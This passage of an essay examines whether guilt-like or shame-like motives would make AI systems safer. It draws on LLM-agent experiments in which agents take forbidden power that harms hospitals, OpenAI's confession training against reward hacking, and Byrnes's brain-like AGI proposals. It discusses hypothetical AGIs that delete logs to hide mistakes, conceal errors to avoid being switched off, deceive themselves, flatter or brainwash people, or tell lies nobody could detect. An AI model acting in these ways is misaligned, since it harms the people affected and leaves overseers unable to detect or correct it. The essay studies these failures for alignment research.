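The game also made guilt easier than it would be outside a laboratory. After each hunt, the researchers' program told both agents whether each had cooperated, and each agent knew what every outcome was worth to the other. The hunt ended before anyone could make amends, so a guilty agent could only act differently next time.

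### A guilt message for language models

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, have learned from much human writing about guilt. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) tested whether telling such models that they felt guilty would make them do less harm.

In each simulation, four agents running on the same model tried to survive for 13 turns. Each agent used one unit of power a turn. They could draw on a shared battery, or take 10 units at a time from a forbidden grid. They were told that the grid supplied hospitals and homes, and that using it harmed people and was a major ethical violation. They could also talk, invite others to meet, or give power to another agent at a "discussion table".

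In the hardest setting, each of the four agents started with 10 units of power and needed 12.5 to survive. The battery held 10 units, so all four could survive if each took 2.5. In the other two settings, the agents started with enough power to survive without taking any.

Some of the 11 models almost never used the grid, while others used it often. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku used it 0.1 times per simulation in the hardest setting, although only 45% of them survived. Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash used it 36 times per simulation in that setting, out of 52 possible turns, and about 25 times even when they had plenty of power.

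Mohammadi and Yavari then added a guilt signal to two of the worst models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B. A "cortisol" variable jumped to 10 when an agent used the grid and fell by 1 each turn. While the variable was high, which lasted about three turns, the program added a message to the agent's view of the game saying that the agent felt "a strong sense of guilt" and "an impulse to rectify my mistake". A second variable, "endorphin", triggered a message about satisfaction after an agent gave or received power or spent time with the others.

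In a further version, the program also kept a written memory of each violation and the guilt that followed. A comparison version had no variables. Its instructions told agents from the start that they would feel guilty after using the grid and satisfied after sharing power. Each entry in the table is the average number of times the four agents used the grid over ten simulations.

| Setting and model | No guilt | Instructions only | Guilt signal | Guilt signal and memory |
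|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce power, Gemini | 36.0 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Scarce power, Qwen | 31.3 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Enough power, Gemini | 34.3 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Enough power, Qwen | 27.6 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Plenty of power, Gemini | 24.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Plenty of power, Qwen | 19.7 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

Every version of guilt greatly reduced the harm. In most cases, the guilt message caused the reduction. Without it, and with only the satisfaction message, Gemini's agents went back to using the grid 33 times when power was scarce. Qwen's agents with plenty of power were an exception. The satisfaction message alone reduced their use of the grid from 19.7 to 4.3.

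Mohammadi and Yavari conclude that the instructions alone were far less effective than the signal, citing Qwen's result when power was scarce, 20.8 against 6.9. But that is the only large gap in the table. In the other five cases, the instructions did about as well as the signal or better. With memory added, the signal beat the instructions in five of the six cases.

So a prompt explains most of the improvement. The signal is itself a kind of prompt, a sentence that a counter triggers. The sentence seems to work because the models have learned from human writing what guilty people do. The experiment shows that these models can act on a description of guilt, and that a running record of violations probably helps, but not that the variables gave the models a new motive.

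The researchers also object that agents who knew about guilt in advance factored it into their plans. Some reasoned that they would use the grid now and make up for it later by giving power away. Mohammadi and Yavari call this "transactional morality" and think a signal that arrives only after the act avoids the problem. They add that Qwen's agents often planned to atone to maintain their social standing, although the reasoning they quote mentions only guilt and helping others. If they are right, a model that has learned about guilt from people may also have learned some of the concern for reputation that often goes with it.

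### Who received the repair?

Agents with the guilt signal apologised, called meetings and sometimes gave away power. Mohammadi and Yavari report increases in cooperative behaviour of more than 1,000%, but the score behind that figure consists almost entirely of messages and invitations. When power was scarce, gifts of power per simulation rose from 0 to 2.3 among Gemini's agents and from 0 to 0.6 among Qwen's. In all six cases, agents that had only instructions gave away power more often than agents with the signal. When power was plentiful, Qwen's agents gave it away 19.4 times with only instructions and 1.0 times with the signal.

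None of the gifts went to the people in the hospitals and homes. The simulation had no action for returning power to the grid, so a guilty agent could compensate only the other agents, who had often been using the grid themselves. One agent reasoned that by transferring power to another agent, it could make up for the harm it had caused. De Hooge and colleagues found that guilty people sometimes help their victim at a third person's expense, but here the help went to a third party instead of the victims.

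Some of this comes from the simulation's design. An agent with no way to help the victim might reasonably do some other good. But the message only mentioned an impulse to rectify a mistake, without saying who had suffered from it, and a builder could easily leave that out of a real system too. An AGI with a guilt-like motive would need to identify the people harmed and check whether they were better off afterwards. Otherwise, it might satisfy the motive by apologising to whoever was nearby.

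The models are also old, and ten simulations per entry leave a good deal of noise. Qwen's agents given only instructions used the grid 5.7 times on average when they had enough power to survive, with a standard deviation of 7.9, so some groups must have used it far more than others.

### Rewarding honest confession

Another approach trains a model to own up, one of the things guilty people do, without building in guilt. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model to write a second output, a "confession", after its main answer. The confession lists what the model should have done, whether it did each thing, and where it was unsure.

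A separate system scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore earns the honesty reward and loses nothing for the cheating. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare this to a tip line where people can turn themselves in, collect a reward and keep what they gained by misbehaving.

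In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a number after each sentence as if it had counted the words, and some of the numbers were wrong. In its confession, it wrote that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. The probability that it broke its instructions and then failed to confess averaged 4.4%. As OpenAI defines it, that seems to be a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. If the model had broken its instructions in half the cases, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations. Most missed confessions came from confusion, for example when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake.

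The researchers also trained a model with an easily fooled judge. The model's main answers fooled the judge more often but actually got worse, while its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI thinks this is because a true account with evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one. That may become less true as models improve. A model that could predict which lies would go undetected might confess to something minor and leave out the serious fault, and a judge that couldn't detect the fault in the answer might not notice that the confession left it out.

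In Sznycer's account, shame makes people hide their failings because exposure would harm them. Confession training removes the penalty for exposure without changing how much weight the model gives to the harm it does. This seems a promising way to get honesty from a system that might otherwise have an incentive to hide its failings, but it depends on developers keeping the reward for confessions separate from the reward for the main answers. If they used confessions to penalise the main answers, the incentive to hide would return.

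The method covers less than guilt does. OpenAI says that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it". They deal with instructions and policies, so harm counts only when it breaks one of them. The model also gets no reward for repair, which is left to a developer who reads the confession.

### Security and apology in Claude

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution describing the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. Anthropic says that it uses the constitution in training and that this directly shapes what Claude does, although Claude's outputs might not always match it. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also cares about Claude's "psychological security, sense of self, and well-being", partly for Claude's own sake and partly because these may affect its judgement and safety.

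This concern is more about shame than guilt. People who take every correction as a judgment of their worth have a reason to deny mistakes, so they find it harder to admit them than people who feel secure. If language models have learned similar habits from human writing, a more secure self-image might make a model less defensive without reducing its concern for the people affected. This is still a design idea, and the constitution is not evidence that it works.

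Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) notes that language models may say they are sorry when they make a mistake. It suggests that training a model to act as a human-like character may lead it to develop internal machinery that imitates parts of human psychology. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

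A system can represent guilt without being motivated by it. A novelist can understand guilt in detail while writing about a character who has none, and a language model might represent guilt just to predict what a guilty speaker would say. A chatbot's apology is also weak evidence that guilt motivates it. Rosenstock told Science News that saying sorry is "basically free" for a chatbot, and that a badly behaved one could fake remorse and then do the same thing again.

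In a better test, researchers would look for separate patterns of activity for guilt and shame, then strengthen each one after the model had damaged somebody's files. If strengthening the guilt pattern led the model to report the damage and restore the files, even when it had good reason to think nobody would check, that would be fairly strong evidence of a guilt-like function. If strengthening the shame pattern instead made it hide the damage, especially when its users were likely to find out, the two functions would be separable in at least one kind of machine.

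## Could a brain-like AGI have guilt without sensitivity to rank?

Language models learn about guilt from human writing, so they may also pick up people's concern for their standing. A designer might have more control over a machine that started with neither guilt nor that concern. Steven Byrnes works on AGI safety at Astera, where some of his colleagues are trying to build what he calls brain-like AGI. This hypothetical machine would learn much as a human brain does, and its designers would write its reward function, which takes the place of innate drives like hunger. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes asks which human social drives the designers should copy.

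He assumes that somebody has already built a brain-like AGI, that other groups will do the same within a year or two at most, and that the machine lies and cheats whenever that earns it reward. He thinks this would probably end in human extinction, and says he hates even his favourite plan and expects it to fail. He also says many of his ideas are new to him and need scrutiny.

### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

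*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, in Asterisk, explains that Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. One starts with little knowledge and learns from experience. The other is mostly hardwired and sends out the rewards that determine which desires the first develops. The hardwired system has no information about forklifts or broken wrists, and the learning system stores its knowledge as unlabeled patterns. It is therefore hard to see how an innate drive could respond to the fact that a colleague is in pain.

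Byrnes proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). People are born with crude detectors for faces, voices and the way humans walk. When a detector fires, the brain registers that it is thinking about a person, and for a fraction of a second it stops attending to its own body. Any feeling the learning system represents at that moment is probably one it associates with the other person. The brain has already learned to recognise its own pleasure and distress, so it can now recognise them in somebody else. Later, just thinking about the person can trigger the same response, much as people get nervous when they hear there is a spider behind them.

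The resulting reward also depends on whether the brain treats the person as a friend or an enemy, and on how much seems to be at stake in dealing with them. Byrnes draws this as a circuit, but a simplified formula would be:

reward = f × s × p

Here f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, s is how high the stakes seem, and p is how pleased (positive) or distressed (negative) the other person seems. Suppose your neighbour and your boss are both friends, with f at 1, and both are upset, with p at −4. If s is 0.5 for the neighbour and 1.5 for the boss, the neighbour's distress gives you a reward of −2 and the boss's gives you −6. For an enemy the sign flips, so their distress feels good. Byrnes would prefer to leave the enemy case out of an AGI, though he is not sure this would work.

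This signal is called Sympathy Reward when the other person is thinking about something other than you, and Approval Reward when they are thinking about you. The detectors respond strongly when somebody makes eye contact or comes up to say hello, and at those moments the other person's feelings are often about you. People therefore learn to want others to feel good when thinking about them. They want friends to like and admire them, credit them for helping and not blame them for harm. If Byrnes is right, evolution did not need to build a separate drive for popularity.

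### One signal with several effects

Byrnes traces blame-avoidance, norm-following and much of status-seeking to Approval Reward. In his account, you avoid blame because a friend's anger at you feels bad, seek admiration because it feels good, and follow norms because the people you admire think well of those who do. Since the same signal rewards all three directly, he does not think people avoid blame or follow norms just to gain status.

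If so, a designer could not easily turn down status-seeking alone. Halving the strength of Approval Reward would halve both the appeal of admiration and the sting of blame. The designer could still choose whose approval counts, which Byrnes thinks would be straightforward because software can recognise particular people on video. Controlling how the AGI tries to win their approval would be much harder.

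Psychologists distinguish prestige, which people get by being admired, from dominance, which they get by being feared. Byrnes attributes dominance-seeking to a drive that is separate from Approval Reward and makes it rewarding when others fear you or submit to you. In a reply to a reader of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he says he thinks one common type of sociopath has very weak Approval Reward, and so little interest in prestige, but may still have a strong drive for dominance. A designer could therefore leave out the dominance drive without affecting how the AGI responds to blame.

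Prestige would be harder to remove. Approval Reward also depends on other people's rank, because the stakes seem higher with a boss or a famous person. An AGI with a close copy of this reward might care more about upsetting a minister than about upsetting a cleaner.

Sympathy and approval look easier to separate. Byrnes has noticed that some people care much more about being liked than about others' welfare, while others are the reverse. He thinks this depends on which situations set off the circuit. Someone who hardly reacts to a voice in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact will mostly learn to want approval. He expects something similar in an AGI. Watching a lot of online video could give it Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, presumably because nobody on the screen is thinking about the AGI. It would have to talk to live people to get Approval Reward.

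All this rests on everyday observation, and Byrnes calls this part of his theory speculative and "oversimplified at best". Studies of people give some support for separating sympathy from approval, although none measured his two signals. Students in Gao's experiment compensated a victim who would never know about it. But people who kept diaries for Parkinson and Illingworth sometimes felt guilty when someone close to them blamed them unfairly, so approval seems to have some influence on guilt.

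Researchers disagree about whether norm-following needs approval. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes psychological mechanisms specialised for norms, which lead people to learn the rules around them, follow them and punish people who break them. If people have such a system, norm-following might survive without Approval Reward. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* is closer to Byrnes, arguing that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and so helped norms to spread. But a child who learns a norm through praise may keep following it later without wanting praise, so both views could be right.

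### Where would guilt fit?

Byrnes does not analyse guilt in these posts, so matching it to his two signals is an inference. Sympathy Reward is the obvious candidate, since guilt is distress about harm and Sympathy Reward makes other people's distress feel bad. But unlike people's guilt in Zhu's electric-shock game, Sympathy Reward does not depend on who caused the harm. It would make the forklift driver feel just as bad if his colleague had broken her wrist by slipping on ice at home.

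An AGI with Sympathy Reward alone would therefore want to help injured people in general, without special concern for those it had injured itself. This would be an advantage over human guilt, which led people in de Hooge's experiments to compensate their victim at a third person's expense. But the AGI would have no particular wish to answer for its mistakes, and would tell people what it had done only if it expected that to make someone happier.

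Guilt might instead combine sympathy with the part of Approval Reward that makes blame hurt. This would explain why people feel guiltiest towards those they are close to. If so, a designer who wanted an AGI to feel guilt would have to accept that it would also care somewhat about other people's opinions, and probably about prestige.

Programmers could also write responsibility into the reward function, so that the penalty for somebody's suffering depends on how much of it the AGI caused. This is easy in the evolutionary simulations of guilt, where the program records which agent defected. In a brain-like AGI, "I caused this" would be one more unlabeled pattern. For emotions, Byrnes leans towards letting the AGI learn by watching people, then having its programmers find and label the pattern inside it that stands for each emotion. They might find a pattern for responsibility the same way.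 But if the AGI had learned about responsibility by watching people blame each other, the pattern might also include how bad it looks to be at fault.

### Two kinds of penalty

Suppose a designer managed to build a guilt-like penalty that ignores other people's opinions. The following illustration compares it with a shame-like penalty, using made-up numbers. An AGI that manages a company's computers has wiped a customer's records, partly through its own carelessness. It chooses the action with the lowest total of penalties and costs.

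The guilt-like penalty is the AGI's responsibility multiplied by the harm. If its responsibility is 0.8 and the harm is 10, the penalty is 8. Rebuilding the records has its own penalty of 3 but cuts the harm to 2, so the guilt-like penalty falls to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the total is 4.6. This is less than 8, so the AGI rebuilds the records.

The shame-like penalty is the chance that people find out multiplied by the standing the AGI would lose. With a chance of 0.3 and a loss of 20, the penalty is 6. Deleting the logs adds a penalty of 1 but cuts the chance to 0.05, which lowers the shame-like penalty to 0.05 × 20 = 1 and makes the total 2. Because 2 is less than 6, the AGI hides what it did, and the customer gets nothing.

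The table also covers an AGI with both penalties. If it repairs the damage openly, everyone is certain to find out. The total penalty for repairing it secretly is 4, with 3 for the records and 1 for the logs.

| What the AGI does | Guilt-like penalty | Shame-like penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Repairs the damage openly | 4.6 | 23 | 24.6 |
| Hides it | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| Repairs it secretly | 5.6 | 5 | 6.6 |

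An AGI with both penalties rebuilds the records and deletes the logs. The customer is fine, but the people in charge never learn that their AGI is careless. The AGI would repair the records openly only if owning up lowered its standing by less than 2, compared with 20 for being caught. OpenAI tried to arrange roughly this when it trained a model to confess without any penalty.

The AGI with only the guilt-like penalty is open about its mistake only because hiding it would reduce its reward by 1 and gain it nothing. If its owners would switch it off when they found out, and it wanted to finish some other job, it would have a reason to hide the mistake even if it didn't care what they thought of it. Reputation can therefore still be useful to an AGI without shame in its reward function.

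Greater power would reduce the shame-like penalty but not the guilt-like one. If the AGI became so capable that people had only a 1% chance of catching it, the shame-like penalty would be 0.2, too small to make deleting the logs worthwhile. If people could no longer do anything to it, the loss of standing might shrink too. The guilt-like penalty would still be 8, and greater power might make repair easier.

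But the guilt-like penalty depends on how much harm the AGI believes it has done. Suppose that with 1 unit of effort it could persuade itself that the harm was only 1, perhaps by assuming that the customer had backups. Its penalty would be 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and effort plus penalty would be 1.8. That is lower than the total for repair, yet the customer is no better off than if the AGI had hidden what it did.

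Whether the AGI would fool itself depends on how it judges its plans. If it judges them by how bad it will feel afterwards, fooling itself comes to 1.8. If it judges them by how much harm it now expects, fooling itself comes to 0.8 × 10 + 1 = 9, and repair scores much better. People seem to do some of both. A person who wants the customer to get the records back will see that believing in imaginary backups doesn't help. But in *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that a desire lasts only if it keeps predicting reward. An AGI that felt relief every time it stopped thinking about its victims might gradually stop wanting to help them.

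### Looking away from the victim

People already do something like this. Byrnes points out that a friend's suffering feels bad, so the simplest way to feel better is to look away and think about something else. The people in Molho's experiment who chose without looking may have been doing this. Byrnes adds that you can also stop seeing the sufferer as a person, decide that they are an enemy or don't matter much, or convince yourself that they are doing fine. An AGI might come to think of the customer as an account number, or as a time-waster who probably had backups.

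Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to think of yourself as compassionate when you know that others would admire you for it. He also mentions love, a general interest in people, and anxiety, which can force people to keep thinking about something unpleasant.

This is a problem for a designer who wants guilt without any concern for standing. In the wiped-records example, suppose the AGI had a self-image to protect and received an extra penalty of 3 for thinking of itself as something that ignores its victims. The total penalty for fooling itself would then be 4.8, slightly more than for repair. But the extra penalty is for being a bad sort of AGI, which makes it a kind of shame.

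The designer could try to discourage self-deception in some other way. Since the false belief leaves a penalty of 0.8, the AGI will choose repair as long as fooling itself carries a further penalty of more than 3.8. A separate system might estimate the harm, so that the AGI cannot lower its penalty by changing its own mind. The AGI would then have a reason to interfere with that system, but people could at least try to protect it. Byrnes suggests making it rewarding for an AGI to pay attention to people, as it seems to be for humans. That would probably help, although an AGI could get the reward by paying attention to cheerful people.

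### Deciding who counts

An AGI with a guilt-like motive also needs to identify who can be a victim. Byrnes notes that people have mistakenly been indifferent to the suffering of slaves, and could in principle waste effort on the welfare of teddy bears. He counts an engineer's attempt to help LaMDA, a Google language model, as the second kind of mistake, though anyone who thinks such systems may have feelings would disagree.

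Innate detectors for faces and voices usually work well for people, at least with those they meet. They would work less well for an AGI that knows its victims mostly as entries in a database. Mohammadi and Yavari's agents compensated each other but not the hospitals. A face detector might lead a brain-like AGI to make a similar mistake, because the detector would respond to the manager on a video call but not to the customer whose records the AGI had wiped.

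Byrnes's instinct is to tune the detectors to people and leave animals out. Animals would then do well to the extent that people want them to, and he thinks people mostly want this when it requires no sacrifice. But people often treat animals badly when good treatment is expensive, and an AGI designed like this would not feel guilty about helping people do so. Including animals also has a drawback, because the more things the AGI can feel guilty about harming, the less it will do for any one of them.

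### Acting hurt

If someone cares how you feel, you have a reason to look upset. Byrnes notes that people can use real or pretended emotions to manipulate those who sympathise with them. A grandmother's complaint about her lonely weekend may be sincere, but it would get her grandson to visit even if it weren't.

An AGI that dealt with millions of people would give them many chances to learn how to trigger its guilt. If it spends 3 on compensation whenever it thinks it has done a harm of 10, anyone who can convincingly fake that harm gets 3 for nothing. The AGI could guard against this by being sceptical, but then some real victims would go uncompensated. Suppose it halves every claim, and a customer who has really lost 8 complains. The AGI puts the harm at 4. Repair removes four fifths of any harm in this example, so it would lower the penalty by 0.8 × 0.8 × 4 = 2.56. That is less than the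 3 it costs, so the customer gets nothing. An AGI that would rather believe it had done no harm could also use scepticism as an excuse.

The AGI could check the facts of each case. That works for wiped records, because the AGI can see whether the files are there. It works less well for grief or humiliation, where a person's display of distress may be most of the evidence. An AGI motivated mainly by such displays would also neglect people who suffer quietly.

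### Making victims happy

Sympathy Reward is about how other people feel, and what makes someone feel best may not be what they want. Byrnes thinks a powerful AGI with only this signal would try to maximise pleasure, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. It might kill everyone and fill the universe with something that experiences pleasure more efficiently. He doesn't consider this the worst possible future, but he thinks the vast majority of people would reject it.

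Guilt built on Sympathy Reward has the same problem on a smaller scale. The driver's colleague is upset about her wrist and her lost shifts. An AGI in the driver's place could pay for the shifts or secretly give her a drug that stopped her from minding. If the AGI is penalized for her distress, the drug may be the easier way to relieve its guilt.

According to Byrnes, Approval Reward usually prevents this in people. We want others to approve of how we treat them, so we learn to respect their preferences and take pride in doing so. Without Approval Reward, the designer would have to define harm as leaving people with less of what they want, however they feel about it. The AGI could then reduce the penalty by changing what they want. The designer might also rule that out by counting only what people wanted before the AGI acted, but people sometimes change their minds for good reasons.

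Byrnes also considers combining the two signals, in an argument between his pessimistic and optimistic selves. The pessimist expects Sympathy Reward to dominate eventually. An AGI that wanted both to maximize pleasure and to follow society's norms might gradually shift the norms until they permitted what it wanted. The optimist replies that an AGI that cared about norms would notice this and object. He adds that Sympathy Reward overrides everything else if it is strong enough and does nothing if it is weak enough, so some strength in between should do some good without taking over. The pessimist accepts this but points out that nobody knows the right setting.

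The pessimist may have conceded too much. A setting that is right today may be wrong once the AGI has better technology. Suppose the AGI's reluctance to override people's wishes is worth 50, and forcing happiness on someone would gain it 10 in Sympathy Reward. It leaves them alone. If it later invents something that would gain it 1,000, the same setting leads it to use force. The reluctance would have to be something that the AGI refuses to trade off at all, or it would have to grow along with the temptation. (These numbers are made up too.)

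### When nobody could catch it

Byrnes also argues with himself about whether decent behaviour depends on the risk of getting caught. His pessimistic side starts from the common idea that people act mostly to gain prestige. It argues that a superintelligent AI with that motive would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more.

He then uses Byrnes as an example. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, which he can do because it could happen. A sufficiently capable AGI could find lies that nobody would detect, and then nothing would stop it from telling them. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation between people of similar power, who can catch and shame each other, but would not make a superintelligence nice to humans.

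The optimist replies that people also care about approval they could never receive. Some are guided by how Jesus or a cartoon character would judge them, and they don't try to win that approval by brainwashing the character. The optimist also points to Byrnes's honesty. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind much, but he is happy to disagree with people in public when he is confident that he is right, although he knows they will think less of him. So Byrnes seems to care more about being honest than about being liked.

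The pessimist thinks that such pride still needs occasional contact with real people who might object, and argues that people who lose social contact or have unchecked power start to think and act unreasonably. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist also suggests that designers might find whatever makes people need this contact and adjust it in an AGI.

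The pessimist doubts this because of a dilemma. If designers keep training the AGI's sense of good and bad on people's reactions, those reactions will no longer mean what the designers intended once the AGI is powerful enough to produce the ones it likes. If they stop training it at some point, the AGI will keep learning about the world, and its old sense of good and bad may come to apply to the wrong things. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable but accepts that one of them has to happen, since human societies face the same problem.

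Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive extreme differences in power, but only if the designer sets them up in the right way. He describes two ways people come to take pride in something. Someone might become a proud wine expert because the people he admires love wine, or because he loves wine himself and so comes to admire others who do. Byrnes prefers the second route for an AGI. An AGI that learned honesty from people's approval would probably learn to seem honest, since that earns the approval. One that simply hated being confused and loved understanding things might come to take pride in being clear and truthful with others.

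Guilt might work in a similar way, although Byrnes does not say so. An AGI that already disliked other people's suffering might come to admire people who make up for the harm they do, and then take pride in doing the same. Byrnes gives a related example in which everyone learns that compassionate people are good to have around, and many come to take pride in being compassionate.

The argument relies heavily on Byrnes's introspection, and people are often wrong about why they are honest. He was also never in a position where detection was impossible, so he can't have observed how he would act in one. Powerful rulers come closest to that position, and Lee is only one of them. Gao's students are better evidence that some decent behaviour doesn't depend on being watched, but they were giving up small sums and had no power over anyone.

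If pride in one's character does survive extreme power, the feeling that survives with it looks more like shame than guilt. Someone who takes pride in being honest and then lies feels they have failed to be the person they thought they were. If Sznycer is right that private shame is an estimate of what others would think, that shame might fade in an AGI that no longer needed anyone to value it.

### What would an AGI lose without shame?

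Other people's disapproval is one of the main ways we find out that we are wrong. An AGI with only a guilt-like penalty would feel bad about harm it believed it had done. If it didn't believe it had done any, being told off would not bother it.

An AGI without sensitivity to rank could still treat complaints as evidence. Suppose the AGI that wiped the records thinks the harm is 1, while the customer and her lawyer say it is 10. If the AGI trusts their estimate and its own equally, it will settle on 5.5. Repair would then lower its penalty by 0.8 × 0.8 × 5.5 = 3.52, which is more than the 3 it loses by doing the repair, so it rebuilds the records. If it gives their estimate a weight of 10%, it settles on 1.9. Repair would then lower its penalty by only about 1.2, so it does nothing. In this example, it will correct the mistake only if it gives their estimate a weight of more than about 41%.

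An AGI would probably give people's estimates less weight as it became more capable, often with good reason. By the time its mistakes could do the most damage, complaints might hardly affect it. Shame doesn't have this weakness, at least in people. The rejected women in Robertson's study tended to feel ashamed even when they had nothing to correct. That sensitivity is unfair to the person who feels it, but it makes a group's unhappiness with them hard to ignore.

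Shame may lead an AGI to change people's opinions instead of its own behaviour. Byrnes considers an AGI designed to want to be a helpful assistant, a property AI researchers call corrigibility. The pessimist in his discussion argues that an AGI that wanted people's immediate approval would flatter them, and one that wanted their eventual approval would brainwash them. Even if it just wanted to think of itself as helpful, it would probably avoid pressing people on their mistakes, because most people don't think it is kind to keep arguing with someone who is wrong. Byrnes ends up preferring an AGI that cares about finding the truth and telling people, even when they don't want to hear it.

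That AGI would be good at correcting people, but it is less clear how people would correct it. Byrnes doesn't remove Approval Reward altogether, partly because he thinks wanting real people's approval has good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness. He wants to balance it against the AGI's other motives but admits he doesn't know how. In the discussion of his earlier post, he said he did not want to imply that giving an AGI Approval Reward was "definitely a great plan".

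A different approach would be to stop copying human emotions. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safety depends mostly on whether an AI refuses to take dangerous actions, such as escaping human control, and much less on whether it wants the same long-term outcomes as we do. These refusals would resemble a person's principles but would not need to come from human-like drives. A designer could then combine a guilt-like motive to repair harm with a flat refusal to delete logs or resist correction, and the AGI would not need to care what anyone thought of it.

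In the wiped-records example, the refusal would rule out two of the four options, hiding the mistake and repairing it secretly. The AGI with only a guilt-like penalty would then repair the damage openly, even if its owners might switch it off. The refusal would not stop it from fooling itself about the harm, but the logs would stay intact, so somebody else could check.

The hard part is building the refusal into the machine. Byrnes says he doesn't know how to turn a complicated idea expressed in words into a brain-like AGI's goal. He thinks dependable honesty can come only from pride in one's self-image, which in humans grows out of Approval Reward. Today's language models learn a great deal from words, so written principles may work better on them. But if Byrnes is right about brain-like AGI, its designers would probably have to give it some concern for other people's approval at first,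 even if they hoped it would later depend on that approval less.
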